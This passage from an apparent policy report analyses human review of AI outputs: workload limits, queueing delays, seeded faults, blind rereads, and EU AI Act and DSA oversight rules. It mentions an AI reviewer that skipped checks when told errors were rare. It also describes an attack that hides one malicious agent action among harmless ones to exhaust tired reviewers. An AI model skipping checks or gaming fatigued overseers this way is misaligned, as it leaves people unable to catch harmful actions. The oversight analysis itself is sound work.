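If the company publishes the extra posts at random, the limit lets more faults through, even though each reviewer has become much better at catching them. Reviewers would have to catch more than 96% of the faults they see to make up for the posts they no longer see. If software can pick out the low-risk posts to publish without review, they need to catch only 83%.

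Two more moderators would bring the team's capacity to exactly 1,800 posts, but that isn't quite enough, because some days bring more posts than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to human review of AI outputs. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait for a single reviewer is:

wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × average review time

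If an agent's request takes six minutes to review and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the agent waits 24 minutes on average. At 95%, it waits nearly two hours. At 100%, the wait grows indefinitely. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a reviewer who wants to keep the whole queue moving has good reason to check fewer outputs as the queue grows. A long queue can therefore prevent the careful review that a workload limit was meant to allow.

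The three jobs differ in who controls the supply of work. A developer that buys preference labels can order fewer. A platform can't stop people from posting, so it has to hire more reviewers, use software or let posts wait. A company that runs agents can slow them down. When the load exceeds the limit, Reid and colleagues recommend adding delays, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. If an irreversible action can't wait, refusing it is the safest default, since the agent can submit the request again.

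Hiring alone may not keep up with the work. Naito calculates that if it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years.

Attackers could also exploit a limit by using up the reviewers' allowance with harmless requests. In a simulation by Turan, one malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval when the system sent most routine actions to a reviewer who was getting tired. If software automatically approved everything above the limit, an attacker wouldn't need the reviewer to be tired.

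### Random rereads or seeded items?

Rereading passed items at random catches some mistakes, but very few. If 1% of items are faulty and reviewers miss 20% of those, only about 0.2% of passed items are faulty.

A perfect second reader would need about 5,000 rereads to find ten misses. A second reader who catches 30% of misses, about the rate researchers have found for Pap smears, would need about 16,500. Even ten misses give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer with ten misses and 40 catches has an estimated miss rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 34%.

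The number of seeded faults needed to measure a miss rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Measuring a miss rate of 20% to within five points takes 246 faults. If one fault is added per 100 real posts, a moderator who reads 150 posts a day would need about eight months to see them all. At one per 20, the moderator would need less than seven weeks, but nearly 6% of the items would be faulty instead of 1%. The moderator would probably become more alert, so the test would underestimate how much they normally miss.

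Seeded items measure only how well people catch the faults someone thought to plant. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the errors planted in psychology papers compare with the errors in real ones. Replaying real near misses, as Reid and colleagues suggest, would make a test more realistic. A company could also model new seeded items on the misses it finds in random rereads, which is a good reason to use both methods.

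Preference labelling needs a different calculation, because most pairs have no faulty answer to find. A developer can give a random sample of pairs to a second labeller and measure how often the two agree. Measuring an agreement rate of 70% to within five points takes about 323 pairs. At ten minutes a pair and $50 an hour, the second labels would cost about $2,700. The developer can also seed pairs in which one answer contains an invented fact, to test whether labellers check facts.

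### Hours and money

The table is based on the assumptions that reviewing a post takes 2.4 minutes at $25 an hour, and that reviewing an important agent action, such as a change to a live database, takes six minutes at $100 an hour. Creating a convincing seeded item is assumed to take half an hour at the same hourly rates. A company should replace these assumptions with its own figures.

| | Posts | Important agent actions |
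|---|---|---|
| Finding ten misses with a perfect second reader | 200 hours, $5,000 | 500 hours, $50,000 |
| Finding ten misses with a second reader who catches 30% | 660 hours, $16,500 | 1,650 hours, $165,000 |
| Measuring one reviewer with 246 seeded faults | 133 hours, $3,300 | 148 hours, $14,800 |
| Measuring ten reviewers with the same seeded faults | 221 hours, $5,500 | 369 hours, $36,900 |

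Most of the cost of seeding is in creating the items, so it makes sense to show each one to many reviewers. But reviewers may warn each other about the items, and a dangerous command that fits one engineer's project may look out of place in another's.

The limit may be better value than random rereading. In the moderation example, 13 people could review all 1,800 posts with a little time to spare. Three extra people for six hours a day cost $450 a day. If sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, the team catches 1.8 more faulty posts a day, at $250 each. Random rereading by a second reader who catches 30% of the first reviewer's misses costs $1,650 for each miss found. On these figures, the extra staff are cheaper if the limit raises sensitivity by more than about 1.5 percentage points. If the reviewers' main problem is that they rarely see faults or don't have the information they need, the limit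 might not raise sensitivity even that much.

An AI second reader would make rereading cheaper, although people would have to check what it flags. Telling it how rare faults are may be unwise. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer was given financial drafts to check for planted errors. When it was told that only 2% had one, it did no checks about three-quarters of the time.

### How can a reread be blind when everyone knows the result?

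For routine rereads, a company can choose a random sample before the first reviewer decides, then send every item in it to a second reviewer, regardless of the first reviewer's decisions. The second reviewer then sees flagged and passed items in their normal proportions. EDPS (2025) distinguishes this parallel review, in which neither reviewer knows the other's decision, from sequential review, in which the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first reviewer's decision.

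Rereading after an accident is harder. Suppose an engineer approved a command and the agent then deleted a customer database. To judge the approval fairly, the company needs a saved copy of what the engineer saw, including the agent's plan, its log up to that moment and the rules then in force. The company has to remove any record of what happened later. It should then mix the request with similar ones that turned out well and give them all to people who haven't heard about the accident, though a small company may have no such people.

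Several blind readers provide more information than one. If eight out of ten also approve the command, the request probably didn't make the danger clear, and retraining the engineer won't help much. If eight refuse it, the engineer probably overlooked something most people would notice. If each of the ten readers reviewed the dangerous request along with nine harmless ones, they would make 100 decisions, which at six minutes each would take ten hours and cost $1,000. The readers would probably still do somewhat better than the engineer, because a tenth of their requests are dangerous.

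After the blind verdicts are recorded, reviewers can look for causes in a second, open review. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct from the records what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. They would measure how accurate the reconstructions are and how long they take, which would also test whether the records are clear enough to use.

### What if the experts disagree?

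Turan asked an AI model to play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The three agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.52), and their majority label matched Turan's own on 74% of the actions. Real people may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but relying on an answer key written by one person is risky.

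A company could have five experts judge each test item independently and with plenty of time. If at least four agree, their answer counts as the right one. If they split three to two in favour of refusing, a reviewer who refuses could get 0.6 of a point and one who approves 0.4. The company should score the experts against each other in the same way, so that it doesn't hold reviewers to a standard the experts can't meet.

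Leaving out the disputed items would make the test easier than the real work, so the company should report results with and without them. If experts often disagree about the same kind of item, the rules probably need rewriting.

The EDPS recommends a formal tie-breaker for disagreements between overseers. Live cases need one because somebody has to decide whether a post stays up or a command runs. But being overruled doesn't show that a reviewer was careless.

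### Which items deserve a second reading?

The value of a second reading depends on how much harm it can still prevent:

value = chance of a missed fault × chance the second reader catches it × preventable harm

If there is a 0.2% chance that a fault was missed and a second reader catches 30% of missed faults, a $10 second reading is worthwhile when the fault would cause more than about $16,700 in harm. Most file edits couldn't cause that much harm, but many changes to a live database could. After an irreversible action has run, rereading it can't prevent the harm, although it can still teach the reviewer something or reveal a badly designed prompt.

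Several proposals use similar criteria for human review. Reid and colleagues would let software handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people any that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, or that affect the outside world. IMDA, the Singapore regulator behind a framework for AI agents, wants human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. Under the EDPS's checklist, more than one person would independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents already offers two levels of approval, in which a person either confirms an action or takes back control to change its details or add context.

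Medical laboratories have done this too. Renshaw and colleagues report that McGill sent every smear from high-risk clinics to a pathologist, even if the first reader had called it negative.

Some second readings should still be random, because the software that estimates risk can be wrong. EDPS warns that errors may go unnoticed when they affect people whose cases nobody samples, and recommends higher sampling rates for risky or uncertain cases. Suppose a company rereads all 100 irreversible actions and a random 2% of 5,000 reversible ones, for a total of 200 rereads. To estimate its overall miss rate, the company has to count each miss found among the reversible actions as about 50 misses.

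Making an action reversible may be cheaper than reviewing it twice. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a second reader has that long to catch a wrongly approved deletion. This doesn't help with leaked data, because nobody can take it back.

### Rotation, separate roles and other proposals

Researchers have proposed many other measures, but have tested few of them on people who review AI outputs.

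Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of agents' code, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks. Neither paper tests this, though Mitchell and colleagues support the idea with a 1996 study of people who monitored automated systems. But a reviewer new to a project might miss faults that a colleague who knows it better would recognise.

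**Separate roles.** Mitchell and colleagues argue that the overseer should not benefit from approving the output. Developers who use coding agents usually approve their own agents' actions, so separation would require a second person, who would need time to understand the task. This is probably worthwhile only for high-stakes actions. Incentives matter even when the roles are separate. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many employees processed notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

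**Practice without AI.** EDPS recommends regularly testing people's decisions without AI support, and Reid and colleagues would reserve some decisions for people. If a reviewer does 5% of the items by hand and each takes four times as long, total time rises by 15%. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who may have lost skill at colonoscopy after using AI, but it doesn't show that occasional practice solves the problem.

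**Deciding first.** Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. This has more support, because Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance on AI, though they add that users may not like such systems. Deciding first is better suited to questions the reviewer can judge independently, such as whether a post breaks the rules, than to approving a command the agent has already written.

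**Flags on long runs of approvals.** Yu and colleagues suggest a second check when someone approves many items in a row, but they haven't tested it. If 1% of items are faulty, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving any given 100 in a row, so the check would often flag careful reviewers. Reviewers could also avoid it by occasionally refusing something harmless. It makes more sense for code review. Yu and colleagues found a 42% approval rate in reviewers' latest reviews, and at that rate ten approvals in a row would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 sets of ten. They also suggest a dashboard that shows each reviewer's approval rate next to later defects in the code, which could help distinguish a careless reviewer from an improving agent.

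Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as often. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may adapt to the measure, for instance by leaving a request open before they click. They also suggest that missing a seeded fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A reviewer who misses 20% of faults and sees one seeded fault per 100 items would miss a seeded fault about once every 500 items. That frequency is reasonable for short breaks but far too high for retraining or penalties.

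## Does any law limit AI reviewers' workload, and should it?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, limits how many AI outputs one person may review. Neither law requires companies to recheck a sample of the outputs reviewers passed, although US law requires this for Pap smears. There is a reasonable case for a legal limit, but too little evidence to choose the number. Requiring companies to measure how much reviewers miss would be a better start.

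### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act's main oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions, education and the courts. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but the article doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers resist this bias.

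Companies that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. "Support" might include enough time for each case, but the European Commission's *Article 26* doesn't define it. The article also lets companies organise their own resources, and a company could cite that freedom if a regulator complained that its overseers had too many cases.

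Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them just days before. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies the amendments as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

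Even then, the two articles will cover few of the people who label training data, moderate content or approve agents' actions. Article 14 concerns the oversight of systems in use, so it leaves out people who label training data. Annex III doesn't list content moderation or ordinary coding agents.

The Act's closest equivalent to rescreening is its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A second person therefore checks every match that the first one accepts, not just a tenth of them. But nobody has to check for people the system failed to match, and "separately" doesn't clearly bar the second person from knowing the first one's verdict. If two checks would be disproportionate, EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration,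 border control and asylum, which are presumably among the technology's main uses.

A European standard on human oversight may add detail. The contents list of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, includes clauses headed "Overload and conflict", "Retrospective review measures" and "Testing for automation bias", and one on the independence of people who check biometric matches. DIN gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments on the draft. The headings don't show whether the standard will set a numerical limit. If the EU formally adopts the standard, companies that follow it will find it easier to show that they comply with the Act.

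### What platforms must publish

The DSA requires very large platforms to publish reports, at least every six months, on how many people moderate content in each official EU language, their qualifications, and the training and support they receive. The rule, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets no minimum standard for that support, such as a limit on hours spent on disturbing material.

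The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to use standard forms for these reports since July 2025. Platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules, and recall is another name for sensitivity, so platforms have to publish an estimate of how much their software misses. The DSA requires accuracy figures only for automated moderation, so platforms don't have to publish a matching estimate for human moderators.

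The moderation figures don't measure how hard people work either. They include restrictions and user reports that software did not handle alone, but not posts that a moderator checked on the platform's initiative and left up. The moderator may have missed something in those posts. *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, by Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, found large differences between platforms in the number of moderators per language. A platform with few moderators may be overworking them, or it may have fewer posts or rely more on software.

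Complaints do lead to some second readings. Platforms must report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, including decisions to leave reported content up. But complaints can only correct mistakes that somebody noticed. If moderators wrongly leave up 200 reported posts and users complain about 20 of them, even a perfect complaints team will correct only a tenth of the mistakes.

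In the UK, Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act recommend that large services set their own targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. The codes don't specify how many items each moderator should review.

| | US Pap smear rules | EU AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum workload | 100 slides in 24 hours | None | None |
| Second reading of what the first reader passed | At least 10% of negatives | Every remote biometric match, with exceptions | Only after a complaint |
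| Record of reviewers' misses | Laboratories count negatives they later reclassify | Not required | Required for software, not for people |

### The case for a legal limit

The best argument for regulation is that customers can't see how carefully someone reviewed an AI system's work. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, writes that the ability to oversee AI "is invisible in the output and decays precisely when the system is good". A regulator can't see it either. An inspector can confirm that a company appointed an overseer and trained them, but Bauer calls such procedures a poor proxy for the ability itself. As evidence, Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. (That is a share of their errors, so it doesn't show how often they were wrong.)

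If customers can't tell careful review from careless review, the company that reviews fastest can charge the least and win the work. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when some laboratories read Pap smears for as little as $1. A workload limit on every company would stop them from competing by rushing their reviewers, and an inspector can check it by counting items and hours. But the count is only a proxy for careful review, because a reviewer can stay well below the limit and still approve everything without looking.

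Bauer doesn't propose a workload limit. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer, but as a control for organisations to use, and their report expressly makes no policy recommendations. Extending their arguments to a legal maximum is an extrapolation from cytology.

Another argument is that a named human reviewer can give false assurance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who must click "approve" on every decision provides no meaningful oversight if they do it without real judgement. A rejected job applicant may be less likely to challenge a decision if the employer says that a person reviewed it.

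A workload limit would remove only one cause of this problem. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes substantive review from "ceremonial" review, where the reviewer merely signs off. It reports repeated warnings that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or when the output is fluent enough. Limiting reviewers to ten reports a day would not make a wrong report less persuasive.

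### The case against

One legal maximum number of items can't suit every kind of review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) accepts that checklists, which might include adequate training for the overseer or a stop button, are simple to apply. But it warns that companies could satisfy them without reducing the risks, and that the list of possible requirements is endless. The paper doesn't discuss workload limits, but companies could likewise comply with a maximum number of items without reducing the risks. Counting standard minutes instead of items would help, although a regulator would then have to approve the minutes for thousands of tasks.

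Employers can also turn a maximum into a target. Moriarty worried about this with Pap smears, and some employers of AI labellers already treat the maximum time per task as a deadline. If a regulator announced that 100 items a day was safe, companies whose reviewers now do 60 might ask for more. Nobody has tested whether this would happen with AI review.

Companies might also avoid a limit by no longer asking people to approve each item. Many now depend on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, so removing the reviewer would not change the system's legal class. But a company could still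 let the system act and have someone monitor it. Suppose a monitor oversees 5,000 automated decisions a day and opens 20 of them. A limit that counts only the 20 would make monitoring the cheapest way to comply, while one that counts all 5,000 would make it illegal.

Sources disagree about whether that change would be harmful. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* treats an overseer as someone who can step in without taking part in every decision, and suggests that good monitoring may be better oversight than routine approval. AESIA, the Spanish AI regulator, takes nearly the opposite view in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025). For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many, because a wrong decision may be hard to reverse. The guideline is not binding and sets no limit on how many actions one person may validate. AESIA seems right that a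 person should check irreversible decisions before they take effect, but its advice could create the kind of workload that leads to routine approval.

The money might also do more good if it were spent on choosing a better AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. For every 1,000 tasks, that is 96 fewer reviews, or about a quarter fewer. Presumably the second system's doubtful answers were easier to identify. Choosing the better system would reduce the total amount of review without any legal limit. However, a company could respond by employing a quarter fewer reviewers, and each of them would be as busy as before.

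### Publishing what reviewers miss

A law could instead require companies to measure how many faults their reviewers miss and publish the result. The DSA already requires this for automated moderation, so extending the requirement to human reviewers would be a modest change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests suitable measures, though not as a legal duty. They include how many seeded faults reviewers catch over time, how many they catch without the machine's help, and how often they overrule the machine compared with how often it is wrong.

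A reviewer who never overrules a fallible machine isn't really reviewing, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, but this becomes apparent only over a long period. Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches half of them, with no false alarms. The chance that the reviewer approves everything is:

100 outputs: 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

1,000 outputs: 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Seeded faults give a quicker answer. With 400 per company, a regulator could measure a miss rate of 20% to within about four percentage points. That is enough to tell a company that misses 20% of the faults from one that misses 30%, but not from one that misses 23%.

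The main risk is that companies would plant obvious faults, which could make their published figures as misleading as the error rates laboratories calculate for themselves. An outside body should therefore write the test items, or at least choose them. Companies should also publish how often reviewers reject sound items, because reviewers can catch more faults by rejecting more of everything.

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, such as an unsuitable insulin dose that the doctor has to notice. It would allow this only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real one. That is sensible for insulin, though doctors will probably be more alert in a test than on an ordinary day. People who review agents' commands are easier to test in live use, since the planted commands needn't run.

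I would start with this duty, because it would produce the evidence a regulator needs to choose a limit. A limit will help if reviewers miss many more faults after 50 items, but it won't help much if they miss 80% of faults at every workload.

### Letting companies set limits, with audits

Each company could set its own limit and have an auditor check it. This would let limits vary by task, but US laboratories seldom seem to set a cytotechnologist's personal limit below the legal maximum. Without a legal maximum, a company could set a limit so high that no reviewer would ever reach it. The auditor would need to ask for evidence of how well people review at that pace.

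*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes testing whether human approval is practical by checking that the time available for a decision is longer than a competent reviewer needs. If an agent's request expires after two minutes and a proper check takes six, the company should restrict in advance what the agent can do instead of asking for approval. As evidence, the paper suggests the length of the queue and the median review time compared with the time available. An auditor should see the full distribution of review times, because the median could be six minutes even if 40% of reviews took ten seconds.

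The AI Act could make some workload limits binding on companies without an amendment. Article 26 requires companies to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, and Article 14 lets the system's provider specify oversight measures for those companies to carry out. A provider could therefore set a maximum number of cases per overseer in the instructions, much as the FDA-approved labelling for the ThinPrep machine set a limit of 200 slides. But providers have little commercial reason to do so, since the limit would make their product more expensive to use.

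### Rules only for high-stakes approvals

A narrower law could cover only actions that are dangerous and hard to undo, such as deleting a live database. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches is a possible model, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist has a similar provision. Such a law would not apply to routine work, so companies would have less reason to abandon human review.

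How much protection a two-person rule gives depends on how well each person reviews. Even early in a session, the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 83% of dangerous commands. If two reviewers with that approval rate made unrelated errors, both would still approve about 69% of dangerous commands. The rule would therefore also need to specify what information reviewers get and require each to decide before learning the other's verdict.

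### Paying when review fails

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, prefers a financial guarantee to a procedural rule. A company that says people take responsibility for its AI system's work would promise to pay the client a fixed sum if the work fails. Only a company that can prevent or repair failures could afford to promise a large enough sum.

The sum has to exceed the client's loss, because the client can't always prove that the work failed:

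minimum promise = value of the work ÷ chance of proving a failure

If the work is worth €100,000 and the chance of proof is 60%, the promise must be at least €167,000. The chance falls if the tool that checks the work uses the same underlying AI model as the tool that produced it, because both may make the same mistakes. If it falls to 45%, the minimum rises to €222,000.

Courts may refuse to enforce such a sum. Bauer concludes that US and Austrian law would keep it close to the actual loss. English courts can allow more if the clause protects a legitimate interest and the sum is not out of all proportion to that interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as such an interest. The company must also have the money, and insurers began excluding generative AI from some cover in January 2026.

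Usefully, this approach rewards the result, whether the company achieves it with rested reviewers, better software or fewer prompts. But it protects only the client. A woman impersonated in an AI-generated video has no contract with the platform's moderation supplier, and neither does an engineer whose work a colleague's agent deletes.
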